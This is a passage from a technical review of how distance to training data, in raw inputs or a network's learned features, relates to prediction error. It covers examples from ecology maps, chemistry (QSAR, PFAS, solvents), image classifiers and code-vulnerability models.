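The threshold comes from cross-validation, which splits the training data into parts called folds and predicts each fold with a model trained on the others. For every training point, Meyer and Pebesma compute the index relative to the nearest point in a different fold. The threshold is the largest of these values after removing outliers (anything above the 75th percentile by more than 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles). They reason that cross-validation measures the error at these distances, so its estimate may not hold at larger ones.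 In an earlier preprint, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) used the 95th percentile instead.

The tests used 972 simulated maps of Europe, where the true value was known at every location. Each simulation trained a random forest on 25 to 100 sites with 19 climate variables. At locations within the threshold, the true error matched the cross-validation error on average, and beyond it the true error was considerably higher. In a case study with 50 training sites, the root mean squared error was 0.07 within the threshold and 0.44 beyond it, against a cross-validation estimate of 0.08. The index had a correlation of 0.71 with the size of the error across the map, which fell to 0.62 without the importance weights.

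The case study makes the index look somewhat better than it is. Across all the simulations, the errors that Meyer and Pebesma estimated from the index inside the threshold explained, on average, only 21% of the variation in the true errors. The index was therefore better at identifying where the model fails than at ranking locations inside the threshold by their error. The simulated values were also a clear function of the climate variables, so most errors came from gaps in the training data. Meyer and Pebesma expect the index to be less closely related to error in real problems, where the variables may not contain enough information to predict the answer even when many training sites are nearby.

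The threshold also depends on how the folds are made. In another simulation, 500 training points formed 50 tight clusters. With random folds, almost every point had a close neighbour in another fold, so the area within the threshold was small and the estimated error was 0.019. Leaving out whole clusters gave a much larger area and an estimated error of 0.036. Both estimates were roughly right for their areas, where the true errors were 0.022 and 0.046.

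The scale used for a variable can affect the distance more than it affects the model. Replacing rainfall with its logarithm would not affect a random forest, because its trees use only the order of the values, but Meyer and Pebesma point out that it would strongly change the area that passes the threshold.

Nearest-neighbour distance is also low around a single isolated training point, even though there is little training data there. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, therefore count how many training points lie within the threshold distance. They simulated a map of Europe with 100 training sites, placed either at random or in clusters, then used cross-validation to fit a curve predicting the error from each measure. The curve based on the count had an R² of 0.74 with the true error for random sites and 0.71 for clustered sites,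 compared with 0.57 and 0.40 for the distance to the nearest site. The errors were averaged over small groups of locations with similar values, and both designs used the same simulated variable.

In the same study's map of plant species in South America, parts of the western Amazon were close to at least one training site but had few similar ones overall. The nearest-neighbour index would not have flagged these areas.

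### Why distances even out in high dimensions

With two or three variables, some training points are near a new input and others are far away. With hundreds of independent variables, they can all be about equally far. The squared Euclidean distance between two random points is a sum of d contributions, one per variable. The average of this sum grows in proportion to d, but its random variation grows only in proportion to √d, because high and low contributions partly cancel. Relative to the average, the spread therefore shrinks:

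std(distance) / mean(distance) ≈ c / √d

where c is a constant that depends on the distribution of the variables. If every variable follows a standard normal distribution, the average distance is about √(2d) and the standard deviation is about 1, however large d is. In 3 dimensions, distances average about 2.3, so a spread of 1 is large. In 300 dimensions, they average about 24.5, and the same spread is only 4% of the distance. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 such distances. In 300 dimensions most are around 25, and none is below 20.

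Mathematicians call this loss of contrast the concentration of distances. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports the same effect for cosine similarity, so switching to angles doesn't avoid it.

In high dimensions, a new input can be far from even its nearest neighbour in a large training set. *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) gives an example with 10,000 random points in a 50-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The average distance between two points is 2.87, and the median distance from a new point to the nearest of the 10,000 is 1.97, about 69% of that average.

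*Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) quotes Beyer and colleagues' definition of when this makes a search pointless. A nearest-neighbour query is unstable for a small number ε if most data points are less than 1 + ε times as far from the query as the nearest one. With ε = 0.1 and the nearest point at a distance of 20, most of the others would be closer than 22, and a little noise in the measurements could easily change which is nearest.

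Error detection requires comparing test inputs with each other, and concentration affects these comparisons too. The argument that the distances from one input to many training points approach a common value also applies to the nearest-neighbour distances of different test inputs. A ranking by distance would then depend on tiny differences.

Distances in real data rarely concentrate this much, because the variables are not independent. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, and a molecule's weight goes up with its number of atoms. Data that form clusters also keep the contrast between near and far points. *The Exploitation of Distance Distributions for Clustering* (2021) notes that the concentration result doesn't apply as long as the distribution of distances has several peaks, as it does when some pairs come from the same cluster and others from different ones.

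*Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories* (2020) reports that CIFAR-10 test images are on average 9.21 from the nearest training image, apparently with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. On that scale, Yousefzadeh's average distance between two training images is about 19, so the nearest image is at roughly half the typical distance. In the 50-dimensional cube, the ratio was 69%. By this comparison, the nearest neighbour is closer, relative to the typical distance, for photographs with 3,072 pixel values than for random points with 50 coordinates, although the larger training set accounts for a little of the difference.

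Low contrast doesn't always make the nearest neighbour wrong. The ranking depends on whether the gap between the nearest point and the rest is larger than the noise, which it can be even when it is small compared with the distances themselves. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) studied noisy data in which the relative contrast shrank to zero as dimensions were added. In some settings, a point still very likely had the correct nearest neighbour. Concentration is therefore a reason to check how much the distances vary before using them, but it doesn't rule them out.

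### Similar molecules and accurate predictions

Quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models predict a molecule's biological activity from its structure. Their training sets tend to come from a few families of related molecules, so chemists routinely need predictions for molecules outside those families. In *Similarity to Molecules in the Training Set Is a Good Discriminator*, Sheridan, Feuston and colleagues (2004) examined this problem at the drug company Merck, using 20 of the company's own sets of activity measurements. The models predicted activity best for the molecules most similar to the training set.

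In *MetaTREE, a Novel Database Focused on Metabolic Trees*, Mazzolari, Sommaruga and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in a classification task. Their random forests predicted whether the body detoxifies a molecule by attaching glutathione, a small sulphur-containing compound, to it. They left out one molecule at a time, used descriptors of three-dimensional shape to measure its distance to the nearest remaining molecule, and computed the accuracy for groups of molecules at similar distances. In both of their datasets, accuracy fell as distance grew. The trend was more regular in the smaller dataset, which they selected to contain fewer wrong labels. This may be because wrong labels add apparent errors at every distance, which would obscure a trend. These results don't show how well distance would identify individual mistakes, because the accuracies are for groups of molecules.

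### A flat result for PFAS

PFAS are a class of more than 21,000 synthetic fluorinated chemicals. Many are persistent pollutants, but laboratories have tested very few of them for biological effects. In *A Chemical Foundation Model Benchmark for PFAS Bioactivity Prediction*, Zhu and Liu (2026) trained a large pretrained chemistry model on 209 PFAS to predict the results of 156 laboratory tests. They averaged each held-out compound's Tanimoto similarity to its five nearest training compounds, then split the compounds into quartiles by that average.

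| Similarity to the training set | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Lowest quartile | 0.737 |
| Second quartile | 0.724 |
| Third quartile | 0.730 |
| Highest quartile | 0.759 |

AUROC here is the chance that the model ranks a random active compound above a random inactive one, so it measures accuracy within each quartile rather than how well similarity detects errors. The most similar quartile had the highest AUROC, 0.022 above the least similar quartile. The standard deviation across folds was 0.10, so this difference is no evidence of a trend.

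The way Zhu and Liu split the data explains part of this. They grouped similar compounds into clusters and never split a cluster between the training and test sets. This prevents leakage, in which near-copies of test compounds appear in the training set and make a model look better than it is. It also removes the short distances at which the model would probably have done best. The median held-out compound had a similarity of only about 0.45 to its five nearest training compounds.

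The evaluation set also contains few chemicals far from the training set. Of the 20,793 PFAS outside the evaluation set, only 26.2% have a similarity of at least 0.4 to the training set, and fewer than half reach 0.3. Most of the chemicals that people would want predictions for are therefore farther from the training set than most of those in the evaluation set. If error rises only below a similarity of 0.3, this benchmark would hardly show it. Zhu and Liu draw the same conclusion and warn that the flat result does not justify extrapolation.

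They also removed whole chemical subfamilies from the training data, which comes closer to changing the distance while keeping the test compounds fixed. AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.79 for a family of ether-acids, but the average fall across subfamilies was only 0.018, or 0.044 when larger subfamilies counted for more. One group of eight sulfonamides did worse than guessing even with relatives in the training set (0.427), and removing the relatives made little difference (0.412). The figures for individual subfamilies are rough because each has so few compounds. There was also no control that removed random groups of the same size.

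### Solvents and the effect of the split

Deep eutectic solvents are liquids made by mixing a hydrogen-bond acceptor with a hydrogen-bond donor. Faraji, Brito Santana and colleagues (2026), in *A Leakage-Aware Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models*, predicted five of their properties from molecular descriptors, mixing ratio and temperature. The data contain many repeated measurements of the same mixture at different temperatures. A random split would put measurements of the same mixture in both the training and test sets, so the shortest distances between the two sets would be between measurements of practically the same liquid.

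The study therefore compares splits of increasing strictness. The least strict one in the table below keeps together all measurements of one mixture at one ratio. The next keeps together all measurements of the same pair of components, whatever their ratio. The strictest tests the model on mixtures with an acceptor or donor that is absent from the training data. The scores are R², which is negative when a model does worse than always predicting the average.

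| Property | New ratio | New pair | New acceptor | New donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Refractive index | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Surface tension | 0.78 | 0.61 | −0.18 | 0.40 |
| Conductivity | 0.54 | 0.56 | −0.23 | −0.95 |
| Viscosity | 0.15 | 0.17 | −3.63 | −2.65 |

On unfamiliar components, density predictions become somewhat less accurate, while viscosity predictions go from poor to useless. Refractive index predictions barely worsen. Their average error was 0.010 in the mildest split and 0.011 in the strictest, and even the fall in R² for new donors may partly reflect a narrower range of true values in some test sets. So even with the same mixtures and descriptors, how much accuracy falls away from the training data differs greatly between properties.

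When Faraji and colleagues plotted error directly against distance to the nearest training data, the relation was not always monotonic. For density, refractive index and surface tension, errors were generally larger in the farthest quartile than in the nearest. Viscosity errors increased greatly with distance under several of the splits, while conductivity errors varied irregularly.

Faraji and colleagues' explanation is that the descriptors leave out information that matters for some properties. Density is roughly a sum of contributions from the two components, so mixtures with similar descriptors have similar densities. Conductivity and viscosity depend on how the molecules move and bond in the liquid, which a fixed list of structural descriptors doesn't capture. A simple test under the strictest split supports this explanation. They predicted each property by copying the value of the nearest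 training mixture, or averaging the values of several. This failed badly for conductivity and viscosity but gave usable, if limited, results for density and refractive index. Distance to the nearest mixture is unlikely to be a good guide to the error when that mixture's value doesn't help predict the correct one.

Interpreting a plot of error against distance requires knowing how the data were split into training and test sets. If the test set includes near-copies of training inputs, the model's very accurate predictions on them can create a strong trend even if distance has no effect among the remaining inputs. A strict split removes the near-copies but may leave too narrow a range of distances to show any trend.

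### Activity cliffs

A single activity cliff is enough to make the limit on error from the first section useless. Suppose two molecules have a Tanimoto distance of 0.1 and one is a hundred times as potent as the other. Chemists usually measure potency on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of 100 is a difference of 2, so L, the fastest rate at which the true value can change, is at least 2/0.1 = 20 per unit of distance. For a new molecule at a distance of 0.3, the limit then rules out almost nothing, because it allows the potency to differ from the neighbour's by 6 on this scale, or a factor of a million.

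For error detection, activity cliffs are worse than ordinary hard cases. A model trained on one molecule of the pair will probably predict a similar activity for the other. That prediction is badly wrong, yet the two molecules are so close that a distance score rates it among the most reliable. Averaging over more neighbours doesn't help if their activities are all similar to that of the training molecule.

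Zhu and Liu found that 54 of the 209 compounds in the PFAS data had the same fingerprint as at least one other compound, so the distance between them was zero. The fingerprints record which small fragments are present but not how often, so they can't distinguish some molecules whose chains of carbon and fluorine differ only in length. Among pairs of compounds with identical fingerprints and results for the same laboratory test, 36.9% had opposite results.

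That is about what one would expect from compounds chosen at random. On average, 20.8% of compounds are active in a given test, so two random compounds would disagree in at most about 33% of cases. The compounds with shared fingerprints may be active more often than the rest, which would raise their expected disagreement. Even so, a Tanimoto similarity of 1 seems to have been of little use in predicting whether two of these compounds behave alike. Zhu and Liu used the same type of fingerprint to sort compounds into quartiles, which may be another reason for the flat result.

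These pairs aren't necessarily activity cliffs, because their structures can differ substantially, as a chain of five carbons does from one of thirteen. A better descriptor can separate such pairs, and fingerprints that count fragments distinguished all 209 compounds. In a true activity cliff, the structures are almost the same, so any descriptor that treats similar structures as similar will place them close together.

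### Pixel distance and image classifiers

Variational AI's *Applicability domains are common in QSAR but irrelevant for conventional ML tasks* argues that machine learning generalises broadly in other fields and should be able to do so for molecules too. Images are the obvious comparison, but the evidence is mostly indirect because published plots of an image classifier's error against pixel distance to the nearest training image are hard to find.

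For simple images, pixel distance helps predict the label. In *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (2022), a classifier that gave each MNIST digit the label of its nearest training image, by Euclidean distance on raw pixels, was right 97.5% of the time. This result doesn't show whether the few mistakes a neural network still makes are on the digits farthest from the training set.

For photographs, the clearest effect is at the shortest distances. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) identified about 800 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images as near-duplicates of other images in the dataset. Most classifiers got 99% to 100% of these right. On the remaining images, accuracy was 0.6% lower than on the full test set. If a classifier had 93% accuracy and made no mistakes on the near-duplicates, flagging every other image as risky would predict its errors with an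 AUROC of about 0.54.

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, used a stricter definition and found that 3.3% of test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, had duplicates in the training set. When they replaced these test images with new ones, performance fell by 9% to 14% in relative terms. This is probably the relative increase in the number of errors, since replacing 3.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images couldn't lower accuracy by 9 percentage points. Near-copies make a test set easier, as they do for solvents, but this result doesn't show whether error keeps rising with distance among images that have no near-copy.

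Classifiers mislabel some test images that are unlike the training images and correctly label others. *Using Wavelets to Analyze Similarities in Image-Classification Datasets* (2020) compares images by their coarse and fine patterns instead of their individual pixels. Some classifiers mislabelled the three aquarium fish in the CIFAR-100 test set that were least similar to the training set. In CIFAR-10, a classifier with only 65 errors on the whole test set correctly labelled cats that were isolated from the training images, as well as three that resembled the training dogs more than the training cats.

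A weakness of pixel distance is that corrupting an image can move it closer to the training data. *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories* gives the average distance to the nearest CIFAR-10 training image for several kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. With random Gaussian noise, the distance rose from 9.21 on the clean images to 10.58 at the highest level. With impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, it reached 11.97. But slight changes in colour saturation reduced it from 9.21 to 9.03.

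Geometry explains why the rise is so small. In thousands of dimensions, random noise is almost exactly at right angles to the line between an image and its nearest neighbour, so Pythagoras' theorem applies:

new distance² ≈ old distance² + size of the noise²

If the neighbour stays the same, raising the distance from 9.21 to 10.58 requires noise of size 5.2. That noise moves the image by more than half its original distance from the neighbour but increases the distance by only 15%. A noisy picture with a plain background may therefore still be closer to the training set than a clean, detailed picture.

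Noise can change which image is nearest. *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (2025) notes that searches in pixel space often fail under even minor noise, and compares images by learned features instead.

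## Nearest-neighbour distance in a network's learned features

A network that classifies photographs well has learned to ignore many of the differences that distort pixel distance. If it recognises a cat before and after the scene moves one pixel left, its last layers probably produce similar numbers for the two versions. Distance in the learned features therefore compares inputs by the information the network has learned to use. It also depends on the network, so the same photograph can have a different nearest neighbour after retraining.

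### From an input to a distance

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, describe a procedure that several later studies follow:

1. Pass every training input through the trained network and record the values in one layer, usually the last before the output. For their CIFAR-10 network, this gives 512 numbers per image.
2. Divide each list of numbers by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares), so that every list has length 1.
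3. Do the same for the test input.
4. Compute the Euclidean distance from the test input's list to every training list, and take the k-th smallest.

Writing φ(x) for the learned features of input x, the score is

z = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖

r(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest training list. The first step happens only once, and modern search software finds the neighbours in milliseconds even among billions of images.

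The second step, scaling each image's features to length 1, can change which neighbour is nearest. Suppose a network has only two learned features, and a test image has the values (6, 8). Training image A has (3, 4) and training image B has (8, 6). Before scaling, the distance is 5 to A and 2.83 to B, so B is nearer. After scaling, the test image and A both become (0.6, 0.8) and B becomes (0.8, 0.6), so the distance is 0 to A and 0.28 to B. Scaling discards how strongly the network responds to an image and keeps the pattern of the response. Sun and colleagues found that scaling was essential, and that plain distance in an ordinary classifier's features performed poorly.

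For feature vectors scaled to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance. Both measures therefore pick the same neighbours, and the choice between them matters only for unscaled features.

Sun and colleagues turn the score into a yes-or-no warning by choosing a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. Taking that threshold from the training inputs is risky. Each training input is its own nearest neighbour at distance zero, so it has to be left out of its own search. The network has also adapted to these inputs, so their features may be arranged differently from those of new inputs. For this reason, *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) uses only held-out inputs to measure how learned features are distributed. The effect can be small, however. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution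 data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) set a threshold that should flag 1% of familiar images. With k = 1, it flagged between 1.3% and 1.6% of new images made in almost the same way.

Sun and colleagues tested whether nearest-neighbour distance can identify foreign images, which is a different task from detecting errors. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it missed 29% of foreign images on average, compared with 38% for Mahalanobis distance in the same network. Mahalanobis distance was better on three of the five foreign collections, but it missed more than two thirds of the images in each of the other two. When Sun and colleagues replaced the network's usual training objective with one that pulls together the features of images from the same class, nearest-neighbour distance missed 11%.

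### Layer, metric and number of neighbours

Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) compared these choices systematically in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*. They used CodeBERT, a network pretrained on program code, to recognise C and C++ functions unlike those in the training set. These functions came from projects absent from the training set, contained security flaws published later, or needed an unfamiliar kind of repair. They measured success by AUROC, which here is the chance that a random unfamiliar function is farther from the training set than a random familiar one.

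The third of CodeBERT's twelve layers worked best, with an average AUROC of 0.739, compared with 0.708 for the last layer. The input layer scored 0.5 because the researchers read the features at a marker that opens every function, and before the first layer that marker has the same values for every function. The best layer depended on the kind of unfamiliarity. It was the third for new projects (0.776) and the tenth for new kinds of repair (0.718).

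Ievtushenko and colleagues also tried whitening, which rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. Without it, a few directions with large variation can dominate the distance. Whitening raised the best average AUROC from 0.710 to 0.739. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) scores each part of an image separately to find unfamiliar objects. Ordinary Euclidean distance performed best among the metrics tried there.

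The best number of neighbours varies even more. For the code functions, the best AUROC fell from 0.739 with one neighbour to 0.676 with ten and 0.598 with a hundred. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. The best number probably depends on how many similar examples an input has in the training set. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training photographs per class, so 50 neighbours can all show the same kind of object. A function may resemble only one or two others, so using more neighbours brings in unrelated code.

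All these settings were best for recognising unfamiliar inputs. The best settings for predicting errors could be different.

### Distance and hull membership in small networks

Bonnasse-Gahot used learned features to test whether distance or membership of the convex hull is more closely related to error. He used MNIST and CIFAR-10 to train multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit is connected to every unit in the next layer, and convolutional networks, which scan the image with small filters. He varied the perceptrons' width and the convolutional networks' depth to obtain models of differing accuracy, but always gave the last hidden layer 128 units. He repeated everything ten times from different random starting values.

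With 128 features, almost every test point would be outside the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot argues that this is misleading, because the features may depend on far fewer underlying quantities. Suppose two units respond to an object's position along a line, each most strongly at a different place. As the object moves along the line, the pair of responses traces a curve. If the training set contains only the two ends of the line, every position between them is inside the hull on the line. In the space of the two responses, the hull is the straight segment between the two training points, and the curve bends away from it, so those positions are all outside.

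To recover the underlying quantities, he used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. He trained it on the 128 features, with a middle layer of 2, 4, 8 or 16 units. He then fed the reconstructed features back into the original network, which he left unchanged, and measured its accuracy. Eight units, and sometimes four, were enough to match the original accuracy, and the more accurate networks needed fewer. He had first tested the method on artificial data with a known number of dimensions, which it recovered correctly.

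With 2, 4 or 8 dimensions, almost all test points were inside the hull of the training data. With 16, about half were. This even split allowed him to fit a logistic regression with both measures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × distance + c × inside + e × distance × inside

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and "inside" is 1 for points in the hull and 0 for the rest. The last term, an interaction, allows distance to have a different effect inside the hull than outside it. Distance contributed most to the prediction. Being inside the hull helped in the MNIST perceptrons, but not reliably in the other networks. Correctly classified points were closer to the training data than misclassified ones, both inside and outside the hull.

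Bonnasse-Gahot judged the contributions of distance and hull membership by their z-values, which divide each regression coefficient by its uncertainty. A large z-value means that an effect is unlikely to be zero, but the effect may still be small. Points inside the hull also tend to be closer to the training data, so the regression has to divide a shared effect between the two measures. Even so, only distance was consistently related to accuracy.

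He also compared distances in the original 128 features. The gap in distance between right and wrong predictions was wider in the more accurate networks. Their remaining mistakes were more concentrated far from the training set, so they were not the networks that had learned to handle distant inputs.

Only the perceptrons trained on CIFAR-10 departed from the pattern, and only under some of the distance measures. These networks classified photographs poorly, and Bonnasse-Gahot considers the exception consistent with his account, because a network that classifies poorly has not learned features that place similar objects close together. His explanation is plausible, but experiments on two datasets with two kinds of small network are not enough to establish it.

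### From distance to the size of the training set

If error rises with distance, more training data should reduce error by bringing the nearest example closer. Bisla, Saridena and Choromanska (2021), in *A Theoretical-Empirical Approach to Estimating Sample Complexity of DNNs*, turned this idea into a formula. They assume that the network gets every training example right, and that its chance of an error on a test input is

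P(error) = min(1, distance / δ)

The distance is measured from an input to the nearest training example in the network's learned features, and the radius, δ, is a constant. The network is wrong half the time when the distance is half the radius, and always wrong when the distance exceeds the radius.

The derivation is easiest with a single feature. Suppose there are N training examples along a line and f(x) is the share of them per unit of length near x. The average gap between neighbouring examples is then about 1/(N × f(x)). A test input that lands at random in a gap is, on average, a quarter of the gap's length from the nearer end. However, test inputs land more often in wide gaps than in narrow ones, and this doubles the average length of the gap around them. The average distance is therefore

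1 / (2 × N × f(x))

The expected error is the distance from a test input to its nearest training example divided by the radius δ, capped at 1 and averaged over the test inputs. For example, with 100 training examples scattered uniformly at random over a line of length 1 and δ = 0.05, the expected error is about 1/(2 × 100 × 0.05), or 10%. With 200 examples, it is about 5%.

With d features, Bisla and colleagues imagine the training examples at the corners of small cubes. The cubes' sides shrink in proportion to 1/N^(1/d), so the error does too:

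error ∝ 1 / (δ × N^(1/d))

Halving the error takes 2^d times as many examples, which is 4 times as many for d = 2 and about a thousand times for d = 10, so the formula is encouraging only if d is small. To estimate d, Bisla and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output, retrained the whole network and looked for the width at which accuracy stopped improving. They settled on 2 for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 3 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

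These values are lower than Bonnasse-Gahot's 4 to 8, perhaps because he left the network unchanged, whereas retraining lets a network adapt to the narrow layer. The choice was also lenient for the harder datasets. One CIFAR-100 network's accuracy fell from 79% to 59% with a narrow layer of width 2.

Bisla and colleagues then trained networks on subsets of increasing size. They chose the radius that best fitted the errors of networks trained on less than half of the data, and used the formula to predict the errors for larger training sets. The predictions were close to the measured errors, but were less accurate with very little data.

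The fitted radii can't be compared directly, because each network has its own scale of features. They become easier to interpret when divided by the standard deviation of the training features along their main direction:

| Dataset | Network | Radius | Radius in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 17.4 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
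| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

On this scale, the two networks trained on the same dataset have similar radii. If the formula is right, a digit can be fairly far from any training example and still have a good chance of being classified correctly, while a CIFAR-100 photograph needs a very close neighbour. This is plausible because CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes sharing the space.

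The match with measured errors is weaker evidence for the assumption about distance than it seems. It only compares average errors for each size of training set, so it doesn't show whether the far inputs in a test set are the ones the network gets wrong. Bisla and colleagues also report similar results with the squared distance, which by the same derivation should make the error fall much faster, as 1/N^(2/d). If both versions fit, the averages are little evidence of how the chance of an error grows with distance. The assumption also can't be literally true beyond the radius, since even random guessing among ten classes is right a tenth of the time.

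The experiment keeps the test inputs fixed and changes the training set, as a test of the causal claim should. But a network trained on less data also learns worse features, which could raise the error even on test inputs that still have a close neighbour.

### How well distance ranks errors

The strongest correlation for individual predictions comes from *MIST* (Gritsai, Richards and colleagues, 2025), which trained a network to estimate mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Each input to the network is a whole dataset of 10 to 500 paired measurements. The training set consisted of about 625,000 artificial datasets with known mutual information.

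To judge how far to trust an estimate, one study stored the learned features of 50,000 training datasets and computed the average cosine distance from a new dataset to the ten nearest. This distance had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the squared error. The model's confidence intervals also contained the true value less often farther from the training data, with a correlation of −0.32. Any number of neighbours from one to ten worked about equally well, and storing more training datasets strengthened the correlation. Distance to the average of the training features and Mahalanobis distance both predicted the error less well.

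A correlation of 0.68 is very high for single errors. Even a perfect warning signal reached only 0.56 in the simulation by Rasmussen and colleagues. The correlation can be higher here because the expected error varies so widely between inputs. MIST's test data include both kinds of distribution that were in the training set and kinds that were not. For datasets of 300 to 500 pairs, the average squared error was 0.28 on the familiar kinds and 8.8 on the unfamiliar ones. Among the familiar kinds, the error was about 11 times as large for datasets of 10 to 100 pairs as for those of 300 to 500. A score would therefore rank errors well if it were simply higher for unfamiliar distributions and small datasets. Computing the correlation within one kind of distribution, at a fixed dataset size, would show whether distance predicts error beyond these two effects.

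Ievtushenko and colleagues found a much weaker relationship in a harder task. They fine-tuned CodeBERT to decide whether a function contains a security flaw. Their data pair each of 8,065 flawed functions with its repaired version, which often differs by only a few characters. On the 845 test pairs, the network was right 61.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

They sorted the 1,690 test functions by distance to the nearest training function and divided them into ten equal groups. Accuracy fell from 83.4% in the nearest group to 47.9% in the farthest. But distance ranked individual errors poorly, with an AUROC of 0.593 and a rank correlation of 0.157. The molecules of Rasmussen and colleagues also showed a clear trend in averages but a poor ranking of individual cases.

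Accuracy also falls unevenly. It was 71.6% across the three nearest groups together, so the second and third averaged about 66%. Roughly half of the total drop therefore comes immediately after the nearest group, possibly because that group contains near-copies of training functions. Ievtushenko and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but slightly altered copies could remain. Accuracy in the four farthest groups averaged 53.4%, hardly better than guessing.

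The paired data probably limit how well any distance could predict the network's errors. If the network gives both versions of a function the same answer, it is right about one and wrong about the other, although the two are likely to be at nearly the same distance from the training set. For functions from unfamiliar projects, the network was right 51.7% of the time but got both versions right in only 18.9% of pairs, which implies that it gave both versions the same answer in about 66% of pairs.

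Ievtushenko and colleagues also used one model's distances to rank another model's errors. They measured distance in the features of the original CodeBERT, before fine-tuning, and compared it with the errors of Qwen2.5-Coder, a much larger language model that they had fine-tuned on the same functions. Qwen's accuracy fell from 68.0% in the nearest group to 53.9% in the farthest, and the AUROC was 0.556. With 1,690 functions, this relationship is weak but unlikely to be due to chance. Because CodeBERT's distances contain no information about how Qwen processes a function, this part of the relationship must come from the functions themselves, either because some resemble the shared training data more closely or because those near it are easier.

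### The labels of the neighbours

The distances so far are to neighbours of any class. Bonnasse-Gahot also measured the distance from each test image to the nearest training example of the correct class. This distance can't warn of an error in advance, because computing it requires the test image's true label, and anyone who has that label can already check whether the network is wrong. It also comes close to restating the error, since a badly written 4 that lies among the 9s is far from the nearest 4, and the network will probably call it a 9. The measure is more useful for explaining mistakes afterwards.

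A similar problem affects one of the stronger results for program code. Ievtushenko and colleagues looked only at repaired functions and examined which ones the network wrongly flagged as flawed. Of the false alarms' ten nearest training functions, 51.1% were flawed, compared with 46.0% for the functions the network judged correctly. A score comparing each function's distances to the ten nearest flawed and ten nearest repaired examples separated false alarms from correct judgements with an AUROC of 0.636. When the functions were sorted by a related measure, the false alarm rate rose from 9.4% in the lowest tenth to 58.8% in the highest.

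The AUROC of 0.636 is not comparable with the 0.593 for plain distance, because the analysis includes only functions known to be repaired. Among these, being close to flawed examples makes the network more likely to answer "flawed", which is always wrong. Among flawed functions, the same closeness would probably correlate with correct answers. A fair test would take all the functions that the network flags, without using their true labels, and check whether the neighbours help to separate false alarms from real flaws.

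### Comparing whole test sets

Distance can rank errors within a test set but put different test sets in the wrong order. In the same study, functions from unfamiliar projects were on average about 0.65 from the training data, and functions with later flaws were 0.705 away. Yet the network was right on 57.4% of the functions with later flaws and 51.7% of those from unfamiliar projects. This difference could be chance, since there were only about 240 functions with later flaws and 300 from unfamiliar projects. It is safer to conclude that the more distant functions showed no visible increase in error.

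The differences between types of flaw are clearer. Out-of-bounds writes, in which a program writes outside the memory reserved for it, were 0.546 from the training data on average, and the network was right 72.2% of the time. For use-after-free flaws, in which a program uses memory it has already released, the average distance was almost the same at 0.566, but the network was right only 54.2% of the time. Ievtushenko and colleagues suggest that a short piece of code often doesn't show when memory is released and used again, which would make these flaws hard to recognise whatever their distance from the training data.

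Rainey and colleagues directly tested whether the share of outliers in a set of images can stand in for a model's accuracy on that set. They trained 50 networks to identify ten kinds of target in radar images, using 806 simulated images with heavy random noise added. The networks differed only in their random starting values. Each image was represented by a vector of 256 learned features, scaled to length 1. A test image counted as an outlier if its distance to the nearest training image exceeded a threshold meant to flag 1% of familiar images. The table gives the ranges for four networks they examined closely.

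| Test images | Flagged as outliers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, similar viewing angle | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, much steeper viewing angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The outlier score flagged every image in two irrelevant collections, one of photographs of small objects and one of pure noise. But the simulated images without noise had far more outliers than the real images taken from a similar angle, even though the networks classified the simulated images more accurately. Rainey and colleagues conclude that the outlier score is not a good substitute for measuring accuracy.

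The comparison is slightly unfair, because 806 of the 1,345 noise-free images are the originals from which the training images were made. It still shows a weakness of distance, which measures how much an image has changed but not whether the change made the task harder. The networks were trained only on noisy images, so a clean image is unfamiliar, but removing noise also makes the target easier to recognise.

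Within a single set of images, the same data are more favourable to distance. On the real images from a similar angle, all four networks were less accurate on outliers:

| Network | Accuracy on other images | Accuracy on outliers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 76.3% | 52.2% |
| B | 84.7% | 68.6% |
| C | 82.8% | 72.3% |
| D | 91.7% | 77.8% |

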